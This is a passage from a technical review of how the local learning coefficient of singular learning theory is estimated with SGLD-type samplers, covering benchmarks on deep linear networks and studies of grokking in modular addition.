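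Chain length can also matter more than γ for keeping the sampler local. For their largest deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues used 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ and γ = 1. Such a chain moves a typical distance of only √(50,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.03 in a flat direction, while the pull from γ would allow a standard deviation of 1. The chain had time to settle only in directions where the curvature h was large enough that nβh exceeded about 1,000. Changing γ from 1 to 10 would have made almost no difference to those runs.

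To choose ε, Lau and colleagues borrow a diagnostic from MALA. They accept every SGLD step but calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted it, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average indicates large numerical errors, so the steps should be smaller. If the average is above 0.95, larger steps would save computing time. A sentence in their appendix, which also appears in Furman and Lau's, recommends larger steps when the average is too low. This is apparently a mistake, because Lau and colleagues' appendix also explains that low acceptance means high numerical error.

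### Starting points and negative estimates

The true coefficient is never negative, but the estimate can be. This happens when the sampler finds parameters with a lower loss than w*, usually because training stopped before reaching a minimum. Suppose that the loss still falls with slope g in one direction and has no curvature there. A perfect sampler drifts downhill until the pull stops it, and the direction contributes

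−(nβg)²/γ

to the estimate. For nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.001 contributes −1 and a slope of 0.01 contributes −100. A short chain would not drift that far, so the estimate then depends heavily on the chain length.

The estimate can be positive even when w* is not a minimum. If curved directions contribute 300 and downhill directions contribute −100, the estimate is a plausible 200. A loss that rises at first and then falls steadily during sampling is a better warning that w* may not be a minimum.

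Lau and colleagues list smaller steps, shorter chains and a larger γ as remedies for negative estimates. However, smaller steps and shorter chains explore less of the neighbourhood, and a large γ overwhelms the influence of the loss. For difficult cases, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps with a longer chain.

Elliott and colleagues chose a much stronger pull, γ = 200 with nβ = 1,000, for a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a small grid world. In their setting the loss is the regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's average reward. They describe three ways for the sampling to go wrong:

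- With a small γ, a large nβ and small steps, the sampler continues to train the network and finds better policies than the one at w*.
- With a small γ, a small nβ and large steps, it wanders off to parameters whose policies perform no better than a generic one.
- With a large γ and a small nβ, it stays so close to w* that random noise dominates the difference in regret.

Setting γ = 200 avoids the first two problems by suppressing the contribution of every direction with a curvature well below 0.2 (last column of the previous table).

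### Reused data and the wrong temperature

In practice, researchers use the same data to find w* and to estimate λ. Training lowers Lₙ(w*) partly by fitting noise, which increases the difference between the sampled loss and Lₙ(w*). In a regular model without the pull toward w*, the expected estimate is (1 − β)·d/2 when measured from the true parameter, and exactly d/2 when measured from the parameter that fits the sample best. Reusing the data therefore cancels the error from the finite temperature in this case.

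This result may not hold for a network that has memorised its training data. Such a network may be close to a minimum of Lₙ but far from any minimum of the population loss, and the local learning coefficient is defined only at minima of the population loss. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from reusing the data in deep linear networks, but their data were far more regular than a typical image or text collection.

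At any temperature, the average excess loss of the samples is λ̂/(nβ), so anyone who knows nβ can check how close the sampler stayed to the minimum. An estimate of 1,000 at nβ = 72,000, the usual value for a million data points, means an excess loss of 0.014. The same estimate at nβ = 1,000 means an excess loss of 1, which in many classification tasks is the difference between a good network and a poor one.

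In the grid world of Elliott and colleagues, the average estimate rose from 28 to 126 and then to 329 as the agent learned better policies. At nβ = 1,000, an estimate of 329 corresponds to sampled policies with an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained policy's, in an environment where no policy can earn more than 1. The estimates may well reflect a real increase in complexity, but they measure it at a coarse tolerance, while λ describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

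### Other estimators from the same posterior

The average total loss is approximately n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ/β, so sampling at two temperatures gives two equations from which Lₙ(w₀) cancels. Watanabe proposed estimating λ in this way, as the difference between the two averages divided by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. Toru Imai's estimator, from 2019, uses a single temperature and the variance of the loss:

λ̂ = β² · Var[n·Lₙ(w)].

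This method works because the gamma distribution of nβK has variance λ as well as mean λ. With exact averages, neither method can return a negative value, since the average loss always falls as β rises. This means that neither can reveal a bad starting point through a negative estimate.

Takio and Suzuki proposed a third method. It subtracts the training loss Tₙ of the Bayes predictive distribution, which they call the empirical loss, from the average loss at β = 1/log n:

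λ̂ = ( E[n·Lₙ(w)] − n·Tₙ ) / log n.

The methods were compared on data from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, modelled as a mixture of two Poisson distributions. The true learning coefficient is 0.75. The table shows the results for 750 data points.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
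| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 1,000/log n | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| Imai | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.066 |

Two nearby temperatures give a noisy estimate because the method divides by a small difference. Moving them further apart reduces the noise but increases the bias. Imai's estimator, the limit in which the two temperatures coincide, has the smallest bias but a larger spread. The empirical-loss estimator has almost as little bias and half the standard deviation.

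Imai's estimator is also sensitive to occasional sampling failures because it takes a variance. An outlier's effect on a variance grows with the square of its size, while its effect on an average grows only linearly. In a test on a mixture of four normal distributions with a true coefficient of 1.25, one faulty run gave 4.07 by Imai's method and 1.59 by the empirical-loss method.

Batch losses cause a further problem for Imai's method, because their noise inflates the estimate. With nβ = 1,000, batches of 1,000 examples and a standard deviation of 1 in the loss across examples, this noise would add 1,000 to the estimate. The method would therefore need full-data losses, at least at some of the steps. The estimator of Lau and colleagues averages the losses, so the noise cancels out over many steps, which is one reason why it suits SGLD.

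Imai's estimator could still be useful as a check. In the quadratic case it gives ½·(nβh/(nβh + γ))². At nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the direction with h = 0.001 gives 0.125, half the value from the usual estimator. For u⁴ both estimators give about 0.25. A large disagreement between them would be a sign that the pull is suppressing some directions.

The empirical-loss method requires a second sampling run at β = 1 to calculate Tₙ, which would add computation for a large network. Takio and Suzuki tested the method only on small models and say the theoretical reasons for its low variance are not yet fully clear.

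### Measuring the volume directly

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume around a trained network instead of the exponent. They pick a random direction from w* and search for the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a chosen amount. In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the original and altered networks. This divergence is zero at w* and never negative, so w* is always a minimum and negative results cannot occur.

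For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate that a random draw from the distribution used to initialise the weights has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing within a divergence of 0.01.

The method usually needs only 100 to 3,000 directions, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data to settle. But a few rare directions with a very large r dominate the average of r^d, so the simple version, though unbiased, has a high probability of returning a volume that is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling the flatter directions more often, using gradient information that the Adam optimiser has already collected during training. Large overestimates are improbable, so they treat the larger of two results as more accurate. No one knows how close even the improved estimates come to the true volume.

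One could estimate λ by measuring the volume at several tolerances and finding the exponent with which it grows. In Pythia 31M, the estimated volume grew as the tolerance to the power d/2, as in a regular model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the Gaussian distribution of the weights limits the contribution of flat directions. Sampling random directions may also contribute to this result. For the two-parameter loss w₁², the distance r at which the loss reaches ε is √ε/|cos θ| in a direction at angle θ to the w₁ axis. Almost every direction therefore gives an r² proportional to ε, which suggests an exponent of 1. The true exponent is 1/2, but it comes from the few directions nearly parallel to the flat axis, which a small random sample would miss.

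SGLD could also yield a volume estimate. The free energy is the average of the sampled loss over all β from 0 to 1, so runs at different temperatures can estimate it. Scherlis and Belrose expect this approach to be more accurate than their own method but much slower.

The learning capacity, which Chen, Chang and Chaudhari proposed in 2023, is closer to the learning coefficient but does not take the limit of infinite data. Lau and colleagues describe it as a version of the coefficient for finite n. Its value changes with the size of the training set, levelling off at very small and very large n with a sharp transition in between. This curve contains information that an estimate at one nβ does not, but it requires measurements at many sample sizes.

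## Testing the samplers against known values

Deep linear networks are the largest models whose exact local learning coefficients are known, so estimates can be checked against them. In two series of tests, on networks of up to about 100 million parameters, samplers came close to the exact values when the step size suited the network. The errors depended on the sampler and the kind of minimum. The test networks also lack several features that make real networks hard to sample.

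### The first test

Lau and colleagues generated deep linear networks in six size classes. They drew the number of layers, the widths and the weights at random, and gave about half of the weight matrices a random rank. For each network, they drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network's own outputs, without noise, as the targets, so its weights w* were a global minimum of the loss. They started the sampler, SGLD, at w*.

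| Parameters | Layers | Widths | Data points | Step size | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
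| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

All runs used batches of 500 examples and a localisation strength of γ = 1, and estimated the coefficient from only the last 10 per cent of the steps. Lau and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of steps once for each class, not for each network.

They report that the estimates match the theoretical values in all six classes, and plot the relative errors without stating an average. The match was about as good when they first trained each network with SGD for 50,000 steps and then sampled around the minimum SGD found.

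Some chains diverged, but Lau and colleagues do not say how many. Their table adds up to 545 runs, while they mention 600 experiments, including failed ones, when describing the computing resources they used. If they planned 100 runs per class, 9 per cent of all runs are missing, and 46 per cent of those in the largest class. These percentages are upper limits on the failure rates, because limited computing resources also restricted the number of runs. They used acceptance probabilities as a diagnostic, and these were low for some of the surviving chains, a sign of numerical error.

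The test compared the samplers' estimates with the global learning coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the local coefficient at a randomly chosen minimum. The two agree if every weight matrix has full rank, but they can differ if some do not. For example, in a network with ten 100 × 100 matrices, one of rank 50 and nine invertible, the local coefficient is 5,000 and the global one is 4,437.5. A correct estimate of the local coefficient would then be counted as 13 per cent too high, so the test would favour a sampler that underestimated it by 11 per cent.

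The lack of noise made the test easier by removing the underestimate that the finite temperature causes with noisy data. Reusing the training data could also do little harm. As long as there are more data points than inputs, the training loss of these networks is zero exactly where the population loss is zero, so SGD had no noise to fit.

Furman and Lau also followed deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs through training. The weights started very small, so the networks learned the target map one rank at a time. At each checkpoint, Furman and Lau replaced the training labels with the network's own outputs, which made the checkpoint a global minimum. The estimated learning coefficient rose whenever the training loss dropped to a new level, and they concluded that the estimate detects changes in rank.

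It cannot have detected them through λ if the hidden layers had more than ten units, because Aoyagi's formula then gives 12.5, half the number of entries in the map, at every rank. The local coefficient cannot exceed this value either, so it stays the same throughout training. The estimates came from chains of only 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, which move about 0.01 in a flat direction. They probably reflect the number of directions that had become steep enough to notice, which is useful information about training but differs from the learning coefficient.

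### Minima with a known local coefficient

Hitchcock and Hoogland remove the mismatch between local and global values in their benchmark by using special and generic minima, whose local coefficients they can calculate. The local coefficient equals the global one at special minima but can be higher at generic minima.

The random change of coordinates that turns matrices of zeros and ones into a test network has to keep the weights at a manageable size. Each of its matrices multiplies the length of any vector by a factor between 0.61 and 1.65. Without such a limit, signals in a deep network can grow rapidly from layer to layer. Lau and colleagues describe their weights as independent with a variance of 1. Such weights enlarge a signal about 22 times in each layer of 500 units. After 40 layers, the signal would be too large for single-precision arithmetic, so they presumably rescaled the weights.

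The benchmark uses 100 random networks for each class and sampler setting. The special minima come from networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The generic minima come from networks with two to five layers, widths of 5 to 50, and at most 12,500 parameters, because the exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as networks grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested special minima at this smaller size to compare the two classes directly. They ran one chain of 50,000 steps per network, with a million data points and γ = 1.

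A guess based only on network width can roughly match the exact values. All layers of a benchmark network have the same width H, and the rank of the true map is at most H/2. At a special minimum, Aoyagi's formula then gives a coefficient between about 0.25·H² and 0.47·H², whatever the depth. Guessing 0.35·H² without any sampling would be wrong by at most 40 per cent. Since widths in the largest class range from 500 to 3,000, the coefficients differ by a factor of more than 36, and the guesses would follow them well on a logarithmic plot. A sampler's error must be well below 40 per cent to show that it measures more than width.

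### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD and four variants. On the small networks, where both kinds of minima were available, they chose for each sampler the step size that gave the best average accuracy.

| Sampler | Difference from plain SGLD | Special minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | none | too low | accurate |
| SGHMC | adds momentum and friction | accurate | accurate |
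| SGNHT | adjusts the friction as it runs | accurate | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | adapts the step size to each parameter | slightly too high at most | too high |
| AdamSGLD | adapts the step size and averages past gradients | slightly too high at most | too high |

All five samplers had a larger spread at special minima. SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) and SGNHT (the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) did best overall on these small networks.

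The ranking of the samplers changed with network size. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave the best combination of low bias and low spread at special minima of networks with a million parameters or more. Their advantage was clear at 10 million parameters, but less clear at 100 million and at 100,000. No one knows whether they would also do best at generic minima of large networks.

Each sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but the two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. With plain SGLD, many chains diverged at the step sizes that made the average correct. These differences matter because the exact learning coefficient of an ordinary network is unknown, so researchers can't use it to choose the step size.

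The adaptive samplers help because the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Plain SGLD uses one step size for all parameters, and the steepest direction limits it. If the curvatures are 1,000 and 1, the chain takes about 1,000 times as long to settle in the gentle direction. RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient and uses the step size

ε / (√v + a),

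where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with small gradients therefore take larger steps. In a quadratic direction of curvature h, the typical gradient near the minimum is proportional to √h, so the step size is proportional to 1/√h if a is negligible. The time to settle then differs by a factor of only about √1,000 ≈ 32. This works best if the steep and gentle directions line up with individual parameters, since the method does not adapt to combinations of them.

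*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used exact values for deep linear networks to choose a sampler for the different task of measuring how training examples affect a network. RMSPropSGLD again did better than plain SGLD. Its results changed little when the constant a and the memory of the running average varied within a certain range, so fewer settings need tuning.

RMSPropSGLD has another advantage when no exact value is available. If the step size is too large, it fails abruptly, with large spikes in the loss and estimates orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible learning coefficient. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, and its loss curve may look normal when the estimate is already wrong. Plain SGLD can also return a plausible but inaccurate number. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore count the abrupt failure as a strength, since the researcher can see that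 the step size needs to be reduced. Underestimates, such as those from a chain that is too short, do not produce this visible failure.

### Getting the order right

For many applications, it is enough to know which of two networks has the larger coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore counted how often each sampler put a pair of networks in the correct order. In larger networks, the adaptive samplers ordered pairs correctly over a wider range of step sizes. They also ordered the networks well at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. This makes sense because an error that lowers all estimates by the same proportion does not change their order.

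The result is less reassuring for comparisons within a single training run. Two checkpoints share an architecture, and their coefficients may differ by only a few per cent, whereas random networks from the benchmark usually differ in width and often have very different coefficients. If the sampler's bias also changes between checkpoints, for instance because training moves the network from one kind of minimum to another, the estimates can rank them in the wrong order.

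### Why the error depends on the minimum

Plain SGLD probably underestimates the learning coefficient at special minima because the loss there is too flat for a short chain to explore. The part of the network that represents the true map gives directions with ordinary curvature. In the surplus part, every weight matrix is zero up to a change of coordinates, and the loss depends on the product of these matrices. With five layers, moving all the surplus weights by a distance t therefore raises the loss only in proportion to t¹⁰.

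Suppose a five-layer network has 25 surplus units in every layer, which should contribute 187.5 to the coefficient. A chain of 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ moves each weight by only about 0.03, so it would estimate this contribution at less than 1. With two layers, the loss grows like t⁴, and the same movement is more than enough. Larger steps would take the chain further, but the curved directions limit the step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that larger steps hardly improved plain SGLD at special minima and made more runs fail.

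The multiplicity also lowers estimates, but too little to matter much here. It is at most 7 in networks with up to five layers, which reduces the estimate by roughly half a unit.

At a typical generic minimum, most of the coefficient comes from curved directions. The benchmark's construction guarantees that every nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is at least 1.2. Even at a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸, plain SGLD settles in a curved direction within about 600 steps, so its accuracy at these minima is not surprising.

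Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates of the adaptive samplers. One possible cause is that their algorithms omit a correction term, which the update needs to produce the right distribution when the step size depends on the sampler's position. Without this term, the sampler spends too much time where its steps are small, because gradients are large there and the loss is high. In the extreme case of a single quadratic direction, with a step size inversely proportional to the current gradient, the estimate would be twice the true value. The running average weakens this effect, and incomplete exploration could hide it at special minima. Comparing the samplers with and without the correction would test this explanation.

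### Why the convergence proofs do not apply

SGLD provably converges to the correct distribution under certain conditions, but deep linear networks violate the usual ones. One is that the gradient changes between any two points by at most a constant times the distance between them. Another is that some function V with bounded second derivatives stays above a constant multiple of the squared gradient. Such a V can grow no faster than the square of the distance from the origin.

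Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, with probability 1 if the inputs have a density. Each entry of the product of the weight matrices has degree N, squaring the error doubles the degree, and the terms of highest degree cancel only for exceptional data. The gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1, and its square has degree 4N − 2. Both conditions allow these degrees only for N = 1, which is ordinary linear regression.

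They suspect that such conditions are incompatible with degenerate losses in general, but the loss u⁴/(1 + u²) is degenerate, with a learning coefficient of 1/4, and satisfies both conditions. It satisfies them because they restrict growth far from the minimum, where this loss grows only quadratically. Its degeneracy depends on how it behaves near the minimum.

This difference also suggests why local sampling works. With the loss u⁴, a million data points and steps of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the sampler overshoots and diverges once u exceeds about 26. A chain of 50,000 steps that starts at the minimum moves about 0.03. If it ran forever, a rare sequence of random steps would eventually carry it into the unstable region, so it has no long-run distribution to converge to, but in practice it stops long before that. Hitchcock and Hoogland see it as a central question which region such a chain effectively explores,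 and no one has yet proved the answer.

A proof of convergence would not remove every error. Elliott and colleagues expect an estimate made with a fixed step size to remain biased however long the chain runs, and they list the size of this bias as an open problem. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) gives the bias of SGLD to first order in the step size. Part of this bias comes from batch noise, and the rest remains even if the sampler uses the full data set.

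An earlier bound that the paper cites assumes strong convexity, which means that the sampler's target curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Singular losses generally aren't strongly convex, and the pull towards w* makes the target strongly convex only very close to the minimum. For the loss w₁²w₂² with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, strong convexity fails even at w₁ = w₂ = 0.03.

### From linear to nonlinear networks

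Furman and Lau conclude that a properly tuned estimator is reliable for deep linear networks. They add that its accuracy for nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians derive exact values for them.

The linear tests show that millions of parameters, noisy batch gradients and a set of minima with many flat directions do not by themselves prevent an accurate estimate. If an estimator had failed these tests, there would have been little reason to trust it elsewhere.

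The benchmark does not test weakly curved directions. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so the pull towards w* has a negligible effect in a direction with an eigenvalue of 1.2. But a network trained on real data may have no gap between curved and flat directions. A direction with a curvature of 0.00001 contributes 1/2 to the true coefficient, but even a perfect sampler with these settings would estimate its contribution at only about 0.21.

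The benchmark also covers only one type of degeneracy. A linear network's coefficient is never less than half the codimension of its minima, but a nonlinear network's can be. Exact values for nonlinear networks are rare. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged without them, and that tuning the chain's settings can be resource-intensive.

In the deep linear tests, errors from measurement, step size, temperature and chain length occur together and can cancel each other out, so simpler models can help find the source of an error. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the losses u² and u²v², adds a known amount of noise to each measured loss, and moves the sampler with exact gradients. The noise does not affect the sampler's movements, so it can change the estimate only through the measured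 losses.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared plain SGLD with RMSPropSGLD on a nonlinear network, a small four-layer language model. They held the other weights fixed and estimated the coefficient of a single attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text. Over step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent coefficient curves during training, with fewer spikes in the loss. This suggests that its stability carries over to nonlinear networks, but its accuracy may not, since estimates can agree across these step sizes and still be wrong.

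## Modular addition: a formula and an estimate for the same network

Researchers have a formula for the learning coefficient of a small nonlinear network that adds numbers modulo a prime, as well as estimates from sampling. The formula gives almost half the parameter count, and the estimates depend too strongly on the sampler's settings to confirm it. But the estimates change during training at about the time the network starts to answer unseen questions correctly.

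### The task and the delay

Addition modulo a prime p works like a clock with p hours. For p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. The network trains on some of the p² pairs of numbers and has to predict the sums of the rest. Many networks first memorise the training pairs while doing no better than chance on the others, and learn to add only much later. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. In a run with p = 53 from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a small transformer exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on its training pairs after 93 passes through them, but took 1,637 passes to exceed 90 per cent on the held-out pairs.

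*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) explains that a network can solve the task by converting each number into sines and cosines, combining the two sets, and transforming the result back. Combining them requires products, since cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. A hidden unit that squares its input provides these products, because (s + t)² contains the term 2st.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a high local coefficient to a generalising solution with a low one. In their account, the posterior prefers the generalising solution when both fit the training data equally well. They leave the timing of the move to the dynamics of the optimiser and do not claim that this preference determines it.

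### A formula for quadratic networks

Their network has N inputs, K hidden units that square their input, p outputs and no biases. For modular addition N = 2p, because the input has one block of p entries for each number, with a 1 at the position of the number and zeros elsewhere. If unit j has incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weights vₖⱼ, output k is

Σⱼ vₖⱼ·(wⱼ·x)² = xᵀQₖx, with Qₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ·wⱼwⱼᵀ.

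The derivation counts the ways in which small changes of the weights can change the matrices Q₁, …, Q_p:

1. The weights affect the output only through these p symmetric N × N matrices, which together have p·N(N + 1)/2 free entries.
2. A unit has N + p weights and one rescaling symmetry, so it can change the matrices in N + p − 1 independent directions.
3. At a generic setting of the weights, the directions of different units are independent of one another until they fill the whole space of matrices. "Generic" excludes exceptional settings, such as two units with the same incoming weights.
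4. If the loss grows quadratically in every direction that changes the matrices, λ is half the number of directions.

The result is

λ = ½ · min( K(N + p − 1), p·N(N + 1)/2 ).

Step 3 can fail for certain combinations of N, p and K, which algebraic geometers call defective. Cullen and colleagues assume that their architecture is not one of them. The true function must also be one that the network produces at a generic parameter setting.

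For p = 7 and K = 10, the network has 14 inputs and 10 · 21 = 210 parameters. Each unit contributes 20 directions, so λ = 100, compared with 105 for a regular model of the same size. The difference comes entirely from one rescaling symmetry per unit. With 37 or more units, the directions fill the 735-dimensional space of matrices, and λ stays at 367.5.

Networks with a single output reach such a limit much sooner. Cullen and colleagues derive the coefficient for single-output networks with biases, again for a truth without exceptional structure:

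- λ = (N + 1)(N + 2)/4 if K ≥ N;
- λ = ½·[K(2N − K + 1)/2 + K + 1] if K < N.

With 10 inputs and 100 units, λ is 33, while half the parameter count is 600.5. A single matrix Q can be written as a sum of squares in many ways, so the weights of different units can change together without changing Q. Most of this freedom disappears when several outputs share the same hidden units.

### Fewer units and one-hot inputs

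A solution that needs fewer units has a lower coefficient. Cullen and colleagues suggest replacing K with the number of distinct nonzero units. If 6 of the 10 units are distinct and nonzero, this gives a coefficient of 60 instead of 100.

That figure leaves out the spare units, which are harmless only while their weights stay near suitable values. Suppose all the weights of the four spare units are zero. A unit has no effect on the output while its seven outgoing weights are zero, so each spare unit adds at most 7/2 to λ. The rank of the Hessian gives a lower bound of 60, so the local coefficient is between 60 and 74.

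The formula also needs a correction for modular addition. Every input contains exactly one 1 in each block, so adding a constant to a unit's first p incoming weights and subtracting it from the other p does not change the network's output. This second symmetry reduces the count to 3p − 2 directions per unit. For p = 7 and K = 10, λ is then at most 95.

The error is larger in the main experiment, where p = 53 and K = 1,024. The formula counts 161,792 independent directions and so gives λ = 80,896. But the 2,809 pairs have only 2,809 · 53 = 148,877 outputs in total, so at a generic setting λ can be at most half that, or about 74,400.

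### The memorising and generalising values

For the memorising phase, Cullen and colleagues assume that the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second layer learns. *Why Do You Grok?* describes the most promising explanation of grokking as a transition from such a phase to feature learning. With the first layer fixed, the model is linear in the remaining pK weights, and λ is half the number of directions in which changing those weights changes the output. Cullen and colleagues conclude that λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

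The upper end is exact in the main experiment. Linear combinations of squares of the form (s + t)², where s depends on the first number and t on the second, can produce any function of the two numbers. Random hidden units are therefore linearly independent as long as there are fewer of them than data points.

For the generalising phase, Cullen and colleagues let both layers vary and use the general formula, K(3p − 1)/2.

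| Quantity for p = 53, K = 1,024 | Value |
|---|---|
| Half the parameter count | 81,408 |
| Generalising formula, K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Half the number of outputs on all pairs | 74,438.5 |
| Half the number of outputs on the training pairs (40 per cent) | about 29,800 |
| Memorising formula, pK/2 | 27,136 |

The generalising value is almost three times the memorising value, but the proposed explanation requires it to be smaller. However, the two values are for different models, one with only the second layer and the other with both layers, so comparing them reveals little about how the two solutions of the same network differ.

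A fair comparison would let both layers vary at both solutions. It would also have to use the training loss, because a network that fails on the held-out pairs is not at a minimum of the population loss. At a memorising solution with unstructured weights, there could be as many independent directions as training outputs, which would give a λ of about 29,800. A solution built from waves might have fewer independent directions and a lower coefficient. The general formula cannot show this, because it assumes unstructured weights.

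### The estimate during training

Cullen and colleagues trained this network with 100 random seeds and estimated its learning coefficient throughout training from the training pairs alone. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for a long time. The average estimate rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed steeply. Its curve resembled the held-out loss curve. Runs with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays gave similar results.

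They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Both the trace and the estimate peaked before the jump in held-out accuracy and then declined together. After accuracy levelled off, the trace began to rise again while the estimate kept falling towards a plateau. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as the network simplifying in a way that increases the curvature in the directions still in use.

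In a second set of experiments, the final estimate grew in proportion to p and to K, as the formula predicts. But half the parameter count, 3pK/2, grows in the same way and differs from the formula by less than 1 per cent at p = 53. The result could therefore mean that the network has hardly any redundancy, or only that the estimate follows network size. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the growth with K shows wider networks use all their units, but spare units could also produce this growth, since each can contribute as much as p/2.

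Higher learning rates shortened the delay and lowered the peak of the estimate. Cullen and colleagues score the delay by the average gap between training and held-out accuracy over a run. A run that never generalises also scores zero, so a low score alone does not show that the network learned quickly, especially as a high learning rate can prevent generalisation. With p = 127 and only 20 per cent of the pairs used for training, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports generalising solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorisation at 0.005.

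### One trained network, estimates of different magnitude

To test the sampler, Cullen and colleagues varied only the localisation strength γ and the step size for a single trained network. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, and at each step size they fell on a straight line against γ on a logarithmic scale. The true local coefficient was the same throughout, so most of these estimates must have been far from it. Increasing γ suppresses the contribution of gently curved directions.

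Their standard settings were γ = 5 and nβ = 30, with three chains of 600 draws each after 100 steps of burn-in. For about 1,120 training pairs, the usual choice of β would give nβ ≈ 160. With these standard settings, even a perfect sampler would count a direction with curvature 5/30 ≈ 0.17 at half its true contribution, and directions with lower curvature at less than half.

These settings also rule out a meaningful match with the formula. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 80,896 would mean that the sampled networks had an average loss about 2,700 higher than the trained network's, whereas a network that outputs zero for every pair has a squared error of only 1 per pair. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat the absolute values as known only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

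Comparisons at fixed settings alone can show that the estimate rose and then fell during training, and when it did so relative to changes in held-out accuracy. This timing is useful because the sampler never used the held-out pairs. The comparisons also show that the estimate grew in proportion to p and K, though the cause remains ambiguous. They do not establish the numerical value of λ or show that the true coefficient fell during grokking.

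Even at fixed settings, the estimate could fall because curvatures changed rather than λ. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and in a quadratic network the curvature depends on their size even when the function stays the same. The estimate would fall if the curvature in many directions dropped below about 0.17. The trace could rise at the same time, because sharpening an already steep direction raises the trace but hardly affects the estimate. Recomputing the estimate over training at several values of γ and nβ would show whether at least the shape of the curve is robust.

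### Earlier estimates for memorising and generalising networks

Panickssery and Vaintrob had already applied the sampler to modular addition in *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, a 2023 hackathon project that used networks with GELU units. For networks that generalised, the estimate was close to 8p, twice the 4p they expected for a single wave-based circuit. At p = 53, the trained networks contained between four and seven such circuits, but the networks' estimated learning coefficients differed by only about 10 per cent.

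Replacing the addition table with a random symmetric table produced networks that could only memorise. Their estimates grew roughly as 0.8p², the number of training pairs, up to p = 25. At p = 25, the trends give about 500 for memorising networks and 200 for generalising ones. For larger tables, the fit worsened as the networks no longer reached a loss near zero.

This is better evidence than the two formulas for a lower coefficient after generalisation, because both kinds of network had the same architecture and had finished training. However, it compares two tasks rather than two solutions of one task, and a memorising solution of the real addition table could have a different coefficient.

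Panickssery and Vaintrob's largest network was more than three times the size of the smallest, but its estimate was only slightly higher. In the later work by Cullen and colleagues on quadratic networks, by contrast, the estimate was proportional to width. The two studies used different activations, architectures and sampler settings, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

For checkpoints during training, Panickssery and Vaintrob kept the sampler from drifting to lower loss by restricting it to directions perpendicular to the loss gradient at the starting point. In their example configuration, the network trains on 95 per cent of the pairs. When p = 53, this leaves only about 140 pairs for measuring generalisation.

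Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, mentions an experiment on fitting sine waves in which the memorising model had the lower estimate. The memoriser was a wide ReLU network, and the generaliser was a linear regression on sines and cosines. Lakkapragada attributes the ReLU network's lower estimate to its many redundancies. The result comes from a footnote without figures and does not concern modular addition, but it shows that a low estimate cannot identify the generalising model when the architectures differ.

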